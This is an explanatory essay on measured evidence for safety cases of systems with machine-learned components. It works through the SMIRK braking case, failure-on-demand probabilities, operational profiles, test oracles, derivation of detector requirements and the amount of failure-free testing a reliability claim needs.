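# Measured evidence for the assurance of software systems with learned components

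## What assurance arguments claim and what measurement would add

Before software is used to control car brakes, aircraft flight surfaces or nuclear reactor shutdown systems, someone has to decide that it is dependable enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. By that definition, a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. A safety case is therefore, at least implicitly, an argument about how often something goes wrong.

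Assessors have often had to reach a verdict without measuring that frequency, relying instead on records that the developers followed approved practices and ran some tests. This is harder when the system has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions, because assessors have no written rules to read.

### A small safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built an emergency-braking function for a simulated car and released its safety case along with the code (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled images. If the detector finds a pedestrian, another trained model compares the image with the training data and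 rejects it if it differs too much. A few hand-written rules then check that the scene is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. If the scene passes, the car brakes at full force.

The top claim is that SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The claim applies only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves steadily in one direction.

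Borg and colleagues split this claim in two to connect it to evidence. The "if" part fails when the system misses a pedestrian, and the "only if" part fails when the car brakes for nothing. They call the second failure ghost braking, and it can also kill, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. They turned both hazards into numerical requirements on the detector. The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. Its steps are roughly that the requirements capture the hazards, the data suit the requirements, the trained model meets the requirements on images it never saw in training, and the complete system behaves properly in simulated driving. Thirty-four items, including data sets, test logs and written arguments, support those steps.

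For the central test of the model, Borg and colleagues used 208,884 simulated images that they had kept out of training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector plus check against training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
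| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding a check brought false detections within the limit, but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. In 25 simulated driving scenarios with a pedestrian, the car with the added check always began to brake at the first possible moment, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a person ran at the car from 20 m away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second. The top claim still held in both collisions because it concerns starting to brake.

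The wording of a requirement has mattered in real accidents too. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to block it unless the wheels were turning. On a wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn, so the software blocked reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway. Jackson argues that if the designers had stated the property as being on the ground, someone might have questioned whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of it.

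### Why software failures have probabilities

A failure is wrong behaviour in use, such as a car not braking for a child. A fault is the defect in the design, code or trained model that causes it. A fault can remain in a system for years without causing a failure, because only certain inputs trigger it. SMIRK's developers found that their check against the training data worked badly on nearby objects because there were too few close-range training images, so they switched it off below 10 m. They had worked around this fault before the function faced any demand (an occasion on which the system must act correctly) outside their own tests.

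The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an earlier National Academies study, attributes only a tiny proportion of failures to bugs in code, and by far the largest class of problems to mistakes in working out and recording what the system had to do. The Warsaw case fits this larger class.

The usual argument for speaking of a program's reliability is that the uncertainty comes from outside the program, because nobody knows in advance which inputs it will receive. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, by a contributor to a mailing list on system safety, sets out this argument. Nobody objects to a failure rate for brake discs, because discs wear and some out of a thousand nominally identical ones crack early. Some engineers conclude that it makes no sense to speak of reliability for software, because it does not wear and a program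 that fails in certain circumstances fails every time those exact circumstances recur.

A little notation makes the answer precise. Let p(x) be the chance that the next demand is x. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then

pfd = Σ p(x) · f(x)

with the sum taken over all possible demands. For a fixed, deterministic program, f contains no chance at all. The chance is all in p, the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions the system meets in use.

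In an invented example, a braking function fails whenever a pedestrian runs at the car from less than 20 m away, and never otherwise. On roads where one demand in 1,000 is of that kind, its pfd is 0.001. Near a school, where it might be one in 50, the same software has a pfd of 0.02. The National Research Council committee cited a real case in which guidance software that had been dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held. The argument that justifies speaking of software reliability therefore also limits it, because a pfd applies to a particular system under a particular pattern of use. If either changes, a new figure is needed.

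### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even someone who knew the pfd exactly could not predict whether the next demand would end in failure. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in the world itself. In practice nobody knows the pfd exactly, and that ignorance is epistemic uncertainty, which evidence can reduce.

A system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and an assessor's confidence in that figure are easy to confuse, because both are probabilities. For example, two assessors, Ada and Ben, might judge the same system differently. Ada is certain that the pfd is 0.001. Ben is 99 percent sure that the system never fails, but gives a 1 percent chance to a serious fault that would make the pfd 0.1. Both would put the chance that the next demand fails at one in a thousand.

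Over the next 1,000 demands, Ada expects at least one failure with a probability of about 63 percent. Ben puts that probability at about 1 percent, but he expects around a hundred failures if the serious fault is present. Fifty successful tests would not change Ada's estimate, because she was already certain of it, while Ben's probability for the serious fault would drop from one in 100 to about one in 19,000 (assuming the tests are independent and drawn from the same profile as real use).

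A useful claim therefore includes two numbers, for example "the pfd is below 0.001, and the probability that this is true, given the evidence, is 95 percent". The second number is confidence in the Bayesian sense. Classical statisticians use the word differently, for a property of the test procedure.

### Approval for good practice and approval on direct evidence

Many certification standards prescribe practices, such as particular reviews, documents and kinds of test, instead of using these numbers. An assessor checks that the developers complied. Jackson calls this approach indirect, because the case for the product depends on whether the practices work. He points to a radiation-therapy machine that had passed US certification and gave fatal overdoses to patients in Panama in 2001.

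Aviation is a strong example on the other side, and one accident does not settle the matter. The National Research Council committee thought the industry's safety culture had likely contributed much to the excellent record of avionics software, and that much of the benefit of standards such as DO-178B, then the avionics software standard, might lie in encouraging that culture. But this judgement about why the record was good gave an assessor no way to tell how much a given practice had improved the reliability of a given product.

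The committee wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and summed up its proposal as explicit claims, evidence and expertise. In an explicit claim, developers state the properties the system will have, the assumptions about its environment and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. The evidence is what the committee called a dependability case, which combines testing with analysis. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build. The committee called for expertise because it left developers free to choose their own methods, which is dangerous if they do not know the established ones. It conceded that such skills were scarce, and that some systems could not be built to the required standard.

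Factory quality sampling does not transfer easily to software. A manufacturer who samples a production line learns about the process, and through it about the items nobody sampled. That inference needs many near-identical products, and software developers rarely make the same thing twice. Physical tests also benefit from continuity. A beam that holds at one load will normally hold at a slightly smaller one, whereas a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one.

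The committee found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often and how badly software failed, how dependable existing systems were, and whether development methods and certification schemes worked. It found no established universal correlation between process and dependability. It still called a rigorous process essential, partly because it helps to show that the software in the field is the software that was tested. But the finding weakens the inference from following a standard to achieving a particular failure rate. The committee called claims of extraordinary dependability made on that basis unsubstantiated, "and perhaps irresponsible". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that one can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest reliability.

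Better records could narrow the gap. Jackson contrasted software with cars, for which US regulators kept data on every fatal crash, then about 40,000 a year, so researchers could relate risk to design features. Some software companies could predict defect rates within their own product families, but industry-wide data barely existed. Seventeen years later Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, still saw no systematic understanding of the relative merits of assurance techniques. She proposed that developers attach "credentials" to software that record each property's value, how credible that value is and where it came from. A reader could then tell a response time measured in a benchmark from one that a model predicted.

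### What learned components add

In conventional engineering, a component has a written specification to test against. The National Academies committee observed in 2025 that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Training reduces the errors on those examples but rarely removes them all, and a perfect score on them does not guarantee correct outputs on new inputs. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rely on assumptions that real use violates. Inputs unlike the training data are a particular danger, yet for camera images it is hard to say which inputs the training data cover, and existing methods have trouble recognising those they do not. Engineers also cannot find the gaps by inspecting a large neural network.

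The committee illustrated the size of the problem by comparing 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is loose. The accuracy figure goes back to a 2019 paper, and the committee gave no unit for the 10⁻⁹. If the baseline means failures per hour, it can't be compared directly with an error rate per image, because a camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. An error on a single image also doesn't necessarily cause the system to fail. SMIRK's detector and its added check missed pedestrians in about 3 percent of close-range images, but the car still began to brake on time in all 25 pedestrian scenarios.

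Because of that last distinction, the committee advises engineers to design systems that reach the target even though the learned component cannot. For instance, they can add radar and lidar for when camera-based recognition fails, or have the component report its uncertainty so that the rest of the system can respond. The assurance argument then has to show that these safeguards work in the specific cases where the detector fails.

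### Four tests for evidence

A number in an assurance case does little to support the claim above it unless the quantity is defined, the sampling is known, the error is stated, and the result could have gone against the claim. SMIRK's figure of 3.2 percent missed pedestrians is a good example to check against these conditions, because Borg and colleagues published enough detail for an outsider to do so.

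Defining a failure rate requires stating what counts as a failure and what the failures are divided by. The 3.2 percent figure is the number of misses divided by all 92,592 test images within 50 m, including 5,580 with no pedestrian. Counting only images with a pedestrian makes the rate slightly higher, at 3.4 percent. The gap between missed images and collisions is larger, because no step in the argument converts one into the other.

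Knowing the sampling means knowing how the test cases were produced and how they relate to use. Borg and colleagues generated their images with scripts in a simulator. They modelled the whole data set on the victims of fatal accidents in Sweden, with extra women for fairness, and the final test images were about a third men, a third women and a third children. Neither mix matches what a car would meet on a country road, and the overall miss rate depends on the share of men. With the check against training data switched on, the system missed the pedestrian in 2,600 of some 69,000 images of men and in 87 of a similar number of images of women. Without the check, it missed 54 and 74 respectively.

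Stating the error means saying how far the measured value might be from the true one. The 3.2 percent figure is given without a margin of error. That margin depends on the number of independent trials, which is smaller than the 92,592 images, perhaps far smaller. Many of the images are successive frames of the same simulated scene, and a pedestrian the system misses in one frame is probably easier to miss in the next.

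The last test is whether the evidence had a real chance of counting against the claim. SMIRK does well on one point, since the detector alone failed the limit on false detections and needed help. The 93 percent limit is less convincing. Borg and colleagues took it from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in a feasibility study that it suited their system, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. The written requirement also allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-frame runs, while the results table applies a limit of 3 percent. One of these figures may be a misprint. The measured 2.3 percent meets only the limit in the table.

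## Turning a safety claim into something that can be measured

To derive a limit like those on SMIRK's pedestrian detector from a tolerable number of collisions, engineers have to decide what counts as a failure, how to count failures and over what kind of use, and how to tell whether a test went wrong. They can then decide how much harm is tolerable for the whole vehicle or aircraft and translate that into a limit for one trained component.

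### What counts as a failure

Aircraft engineers grade failures by their worst credible effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the lower the probability they allow. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of a "minor" failure, which slightly reduces safety margins, causes passengers discomfort or adds a little to the crew's work. US guidance for small aeroplanes allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour for such a failure.

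Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign, adapting a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as equivalent to losing the warning function. Pai separates the two because the system can be on and available and still not warn. This difference matters a good deal for a learned component, because a detector that misses a sign gives the same output as one looking at an empty taxiway, while a dead camera is fairly easy to notice.

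Engineers also have to choose what to compare the system's behaviour with. John Musa, who developed methods for measuring software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories, defines a failure as a departure from what users need in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999). By that definition the A320 software at Warsaw failed, because the pilots needed reverse thrust. An engineer who counted departures from the written requirement instead would have recorded no failure.

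### Choosing the measure and its unit

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, match four common measures to the kinds of system they suit.

| Measure | Where it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The system continuously controls something dangerous | Flight control |
| Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | The system acts only when something else has gone wrong | Reactor shutdown |
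| Probability of finishing a mission without failure | The task has a natural length | One flight |
| Availability, the share of time the system is working | Losses grow with downtime | Telephone switch |

Requirements are hard to compare until they are in the same unit. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for airliner flight control and a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ for some nuclear protection systems. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would mean one unprotected emergency in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The nuclear requirement would then be only about ten times looser than the flight control one, although the original figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

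A road vehicle usually needs more than one measure. Steering is continuous, so a failure rate per hour or per mile suits it. Emergency braking needs two measures: a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for missed pedestrians, because the system can miss a pedestrian only when one is there, and a rate per hour or per mile for ghost braking (braking for no obstacle), because that can happen at any moment.

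Availability can hide differences that matter for safety. In *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Musa and Williams (2014) describe a system that fails 0.1 times an hour and takes half an hour to restore. Over ten hours it is down for half an hour, so its availability is 95 percent. A system that fails once an hour and recovers in three minutes has the same availability but ten times as many failures. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini thought frequent short outages were probably more dangerous than rare long ones, and suggested tracking the rate of incidents as well as total downtime.

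The unit of exposure is also a choice. Safety-related failures of flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight. Suppose a control system fails on one landing in a million and at no other time. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour on ten-hour flights and 10⁻⁶ per hour on one-hour flights, although the software and the danger of each landing are the same. A rate per mile for a car has a similar problem, because a mile of motorway has far fewer pedestrians than a mile of city street.

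### Describing how people will use the system

The measure also needs an operational profile. Musa (1993) set out a systematic way to build one in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. Engineers first identify everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators, other computers and the product itself. They list the operations each one starts and ask experts to look for gaps. Next they find out how often each operation occurs, preferably from the logs of an earlier release, and otherwise from business data or expert estimates. Dividing each rate by the total gives the probabilities in the profile. Musa and Williams estimate that a typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations, and that each operation takes roughly half an hour of staff time.

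Musa's example, adapted from an AT&T project, is a call-forwarding service. Fax calls make up 15 percent of its operations, adding a subscriber 0.05 percent, and recovery from a hardware failure one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 operations would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no hardware recovery, yet that may be when correct behaviour matters most. Musa therefore allocated tests according to how critical each operation was as well as how often it occurred. This is sensible, but it means the raw share of failed tests no longer estimates the failure rate, so testers have to weight the results for each operation by how often it occurs in use.

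The scenes a car's camera might record can't be listed the way a telephone service's operations can. One alternative is to describe the conditions that produce the inputs. Luqi, Berzins and Dailey (2009) proposed this for naval weapon software in *Driving Automated Open-Architecture Testing*. Their method estimates a probability distribution for each input from recorded data and draws test cases from those distributions. They warned that because the records are finite, the resulting profile has its own statistical error, which its developers should calculate.

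They also warned that inputs depend on one another. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of drives and 20 percent of drives take place in the dark. If rain and darkness are independent, 2 percent of drives are both wet and dark. If it rains only at night, the share is 10 percent. A tester who knew only the two separate figures could test the hardest conditions only a fifth as often as they occur.

### Why an operational design domain is not a profile

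An ODD covers many of the same conditions as a profile, such as weather, time of day and kinds of road, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes it as fixing boundaries. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes the underlying operational domain as a set of combinations of attribute values. Such a set contains no information about how often each combination occurs. Ordinary roads and roads near a school could belong to the same ODD, even for a braking function whose pfd is 20 times higher near the school.

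The ODD determines which failures count against the claim. If it permits "light rain" without a threshold, a developer could exclude a failure afterwards by calling the rain heavy. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) recommends sharp boundaries because they make it possible to measure how much of the domain the tests cover. Such boundaries can be hard to write. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes ODDs as necessarily approximate and points out that one detailed framework cannot express limits on combinations of conditions. For example, an engineer might want to allow rain and allow speeds of 70 km/h, but not both together.

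A failure rate that applies only inside the ODD also leaves out the times when the system operates outside it. A complete claim needs an estimate of how often that happens, or evidence that something reliably prevents it.

Components need the same treatment. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives each component its own ODD, the part of the system's domain in which the component has to work. A component's profile can differ greatly from the system's. For example, SMIRK's detector receives images only when the radar triggers it, so it sees a different mix of scenes from the one the car drives through. The term ODD is also used in different ways. Pai treats a careful account of the input probabilities as part of defining an ODD, so a reader has to check whether a document that mentions an ODD includes those probabilities.

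### Deciding whether a test failed

A test oracle is whatever determines whether the system's output on a test was correct. It may be a program, a human expert or a set of labels that people attached to images beforehand. The definition of failure limits how good an oracle can be.

Oracles also make mistakes, and when failures are rare even a small error can swamp the result. Let r be the true share of tests that fail, a the share of failures the oracle overlooks, and b the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags. The share of tests it flags is then

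flagged share = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

Suppose a system fails on 20 of 100,000 tests, and the oracle overlooks a fifth of failures and wrongly flags one correct output in 1,000. The oracle will flag about 116 tests, nearly six times the true number of failures. People can recheck all 116 and discard the 100 or so false alarms. The four overlooked failures are much harder to find, because they are among almost 99,900 tests that the oracle marked as passes. Rechecking 1,000 of those at random would have about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the four.

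A more practical check is to give the oracle outputs already known to be wrong and count how many it misses. The result estimates a if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An assessor who skips this step has no basis for assuming that a is zero. In this example, the rechecked count would make the system look 20 percent more reliable than it is. Human labels for images raise the same problem on a larger scale.

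### From system risk to a target

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a reliability target should follow from the consequences of failure. US rules require airliners to be reliable enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually translate this as no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour.

That number looks absurdly strict until someone multiplies it by a fleet. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini considered 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime. If each flies about nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates roughly 100 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is

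1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or about one in ten. This covers only one of the critical systems on each aircraft. With ten such systems, all exactly at the limit and failing independently, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in the fleet would be about 63 percent. Littlewood and Strigini therefore thought the requirement not unreasonable, although they doubted that anyone could show that complex software met it.

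The 10⁻⁹ figure formally excluded software faults. Under aviation guidance, developers follow a more rigorous process for software whose failure would be more severe, rather than estimating its probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini objected that it makes little sense to exempt software when engineers quantify every other part of the risk. The exemption is harder still to defend for a learned component, because its developers already describe its performance as an error rate. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for such components.

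Targets need not always be so strict. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where the human work the robot replaces is quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could still reduce the risk.

The system's target failure rate then has to be divided among its parts. In the simplest case, the system fails if any part fails, and when failures are rare, its failure rate is roughly the sum of the parts' rates. Musa and Williams allow the call-forwarding service 200 failures per million calls. The telephone network accounts for 95 of these, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves 100 for the new software. If a second part can catch the first part's error, the calculation depends on how often both fail together.

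### Passing the target to a learned component

Pai's warning system uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs. A simple rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 successive images. The number 12 comes from the stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of about 15 metres per second, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. The camera has to detect signs from 85 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds to confirm the sign, enough for 12 images at roughly ten a second.

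The pilot looking out of the window is the main protection, and the system is a backup for when the pilot is distracted. That is why Dmitriev and colleagues rated its failure as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller failures cause a larger one, to give missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They assumed two signs per flight, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign. (Pai labels this figure "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, but the halving makes sense only if the unit is one sign.)

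Pai then works out how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. The system fails to confirm a sign when at least seven of the 12 images are misses. If each image is an independent trial with the same miss probability p, the binomial formula gives

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network therefore has to find the sign in at least 90 percent of test images that contain one.

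He also asks how many test images are needed for the measured miss rate to be close enough to the true one. He allows an error of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding it. Under a general inequality that holds for any distribution of images, this requires 26,393 independent samples.

The calculation is useful because it replaces an arbitrary accuracy target with one that can be traced to a reason. However, the target can depend heavily on the choice of model. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different approximation, which let the network miss 19 percent of images as long as five hits were enough to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, a system with those settings would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

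Its weak point is the assumption of independence, which Pai acknowledges is false for successive images. He defends it as a way to set requirements, and says that verification has to use realistic, dependent images. He argues that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a component that meets all the requirements will also meet the safety objective. That argument holds only if the verification includes the limit on missed signs, because the limit on single images is not enough.

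Suppose low sun hides the sign in every image on one approach in 1,000, and the network misses the sign in 5 percent of images at random on all other approaches. The network finds the sign in about 95 percent of images overall, above the required 90 percent, but the system misses one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit. The worst case is exactly seven misses on each failed approach and none on the others. A network that only just met the 90 percent requirement would then miss about 17 percent of signs.

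### Why a good model score is not a hazard rate

Machine-learning developers usually report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Precision is the share of reported detections that are real. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and Pai's 90 percent requirement applies to this measure. Each of the three omits information needed to calculate a hazard rate.

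Accuracy and precision depend on the mix of test images. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of signs and wrongly reports a sign in 0.1 percent of images that have none. Its precision is 99 percent if one test image in ten contains a sign, but 47 percent if only one in 1,000 does. A program that never reported a sign would be 99.9 percent accurate on a test set where one image in 1,000 contains a sign.

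Recall does not depend on how common signs are, but it does not measure false alarms. Pai left false alarms out of his requirements and assumed that nothing else in view resembled a No Entry sign. He acknowledges that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

To get from missed objects to harm, an assessor needs at least

harm per hour = demands per hour × pfd × share of failures that cause harm

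The middle term, the pfd, depends not only on recall on single images but also on how misses cluster and how the rest of the system combines the images. The other two terms describe the operating environment and whatever might prevent harm after a failure, such as an attentive pilot. False alarms need a separate calculation. SMIRK's rate of 0.015 percent false detections per image would mean about five false detections an hour if the detector processed ten images a second continuously. But the detector runs only when the radar triggers it, so the rate of ghost braking also depends on how often that happens.

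### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test can produce precise, repeatable scores from correctly labelled data and still lack construct validity. The National Academies committee distinguished between evaluating a model and evaluating the whole system where people will use it, and found that methods for evaluating whole systems were especially undeveloped. It concluded that general performance metrics are usually not enough to judge safety, and that researchers were still working out how to relate system metrics to model metrics.

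A safety measure may be a poor one if another reasonable definition of the same property ranks the systems differently. This happened with SMIRK, where an added check reduced false detections but increased missed pedestrians. Both counts may be right, but neither alone measures safety. To choose between the versions with and without the check, an assessor needs to estimate how often each error leads to a collision and how bad the collision would be. The choice of definition matters less if several defensible ones rank the systems the same way.

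Another indication is a score that improves while the harm stays the same. In the low-sun example, developers might retrain the network until it missed only 1 percent of images on ordinary approaches. Recall would rise from about 95 to 99 percent, but the system would still miss one sign in 1,000, because nearly all the signs it missed were on low-sun approaches, where its performance had not changed. General-purpose models raise the same concern when a benchmark score is used as a measure of behaviour in real work.

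Developers can look for a mismatch between a metric and the safety outcome by comparing several versions of a system on both, for example recall on single images and missed signs over complete approaches. If versions with better recall do not miss fewer signs, recall is the wrong thing to optimise. Measuring missed signs directly is safer but requires far more testing, because a complete approach counts as one trial however many images it contains. Checking a limit of two misses in 10,000 approaches takes many thousands of trials.

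## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A warning system that misses exactly two No Entry signs in 10,000, the limit in Pai's example, has about an 82 percent chance of getting through 1,000 approaches without a miss. A test of that size with no misses is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the limit. The same system has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a miss, so a tester who sees that result can conclude with about 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below the limit.

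### Counting failure-free tests

The same reasoning works for any limit. Let p be the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (pfd), and suppose a system is exactly at that limit. If the tests are independent and come from the operational profile, the system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse system has a smaller chance. The tester chooses n so that this probability equals 1 − C, where C is the required confidence:

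(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, a tester needs roughly 3/p tests without a failure for 95 percent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 percent.

A tester can also allow one failure. The probability of at most one failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives about 4.7/p tests at 95 percent confidence and 6.6/p at 99 percent.

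| Limit on pfd | 95%, no failures | 95%, one failure | 99%, no failures | 99%, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4,600 | 6,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 46,000 | 66,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 460,000 | 660,000 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent increases the number of tests needed by about half, but making the failure limit ten times stricter increases it tenfold. For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours, and showing that the failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ failure-free hours at 95 percent confidence.

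Confidence is used here in its classical sense. At 99 percent confidence, the procedure would pass a system exactly at the limit only 1 percent of the time, and at 95 percent confidence, 5 percent of the time. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular system meets the limit.

Allowing one failure requires more tests but makes it less likely that a good system is rejected. With a limit of 10⁻⁴, a system ten times better than required has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 46,000 tests. If the rule allows one failure in 66,000 tests, the chance of rejecting that system drops to about 14 percent. The tester has to choose the rule in advance. Someone who plans 46,000 tests and extends them to 66,000 only after seeing a failure gives a system at the limit a 1.6 percent chance of passing instead of 1 percent. The developers also have to leave the fault in place,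 because repairing it would produce a different program from the one tested.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how long a system that has not yet failed will keep going. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. They represented complete ignorance by treating every value of λ as equally likely before the test. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that distribution gives

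P(no failure for t more hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, it has an even chance of another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. To have an even chance of another 10⁹, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

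Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting belief is rather unrealistic. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one. Even so, after t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the rate is below 4.6/t₀, which agrees with the classical formula.

They also tried a more optimistic assessor, who had faith in the methods the developers had used. The system was required to have a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasted only 1,000. In one of their examples, the assessor put that chance at 46 percent before the test and 50 percent after it, which met the requirement. Such an assessor needs good evidence for the initial belief, because nearly all of the conclusion comes from it.

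### What the calculation assumes

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the conditions under which these formulas are valid, including that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in future use. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode that suspends its normal function. Records of ordinary use would not include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail there, no matter how long it has run without failure elsewhere. More generally, if the tests leave out a kind of demand that makes up one in 1,000 real demands, the pfd could be about 10⁻³ even after a million tests without failure.

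Software can also depend on an input that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer told assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

The tests must also be independent, which is a problem for software that keeps information from one execution to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by treating everything the software receives between resets as a single input. This suits a reactor protection system that acts briefly and returns to a fixed starting state. It is much less helpful for an operating system that runs for a month between restarts, because 46,000 such runs would take one computer more than 3,800 years. Tests that nearly repeat one another, like SMIRK's successive camera frames, are not independent either.

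The test oracle has to detect every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the tester needs about 57,600 tests with no detected failures, instead of 46,000, to show with 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure per test is at most 10⁻⁴. The software also has to stay the same throughout. After a change, the count starts again unless the developers can show that the change does not affect the earlier results.

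### The dispute over "proven in use"

Suppliers often want to reuse software with a long operating history, and argue that it is "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives guidance on such claims in Part 7, Annex D. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. A table in the annex gives a number of failure-free demands or hours for each level.

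*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex table. For a SIL 4 function that acts on demand, the pfd must be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The table uses the stricter end of that range and requires 460,000 demands without a failure for 99 percent confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood's own table uses the looser end and requires 46,000. One entry in the annex table, as Daniels and Tudor print it, must be wrong, because it requires less evidence for greater confidence. For continuous functions at SIL 1, it requires 4.6 × 10⁵ hours at 99 percent confidence but 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95 percent. The first figure should presumably be 4.6 × 10⁶.

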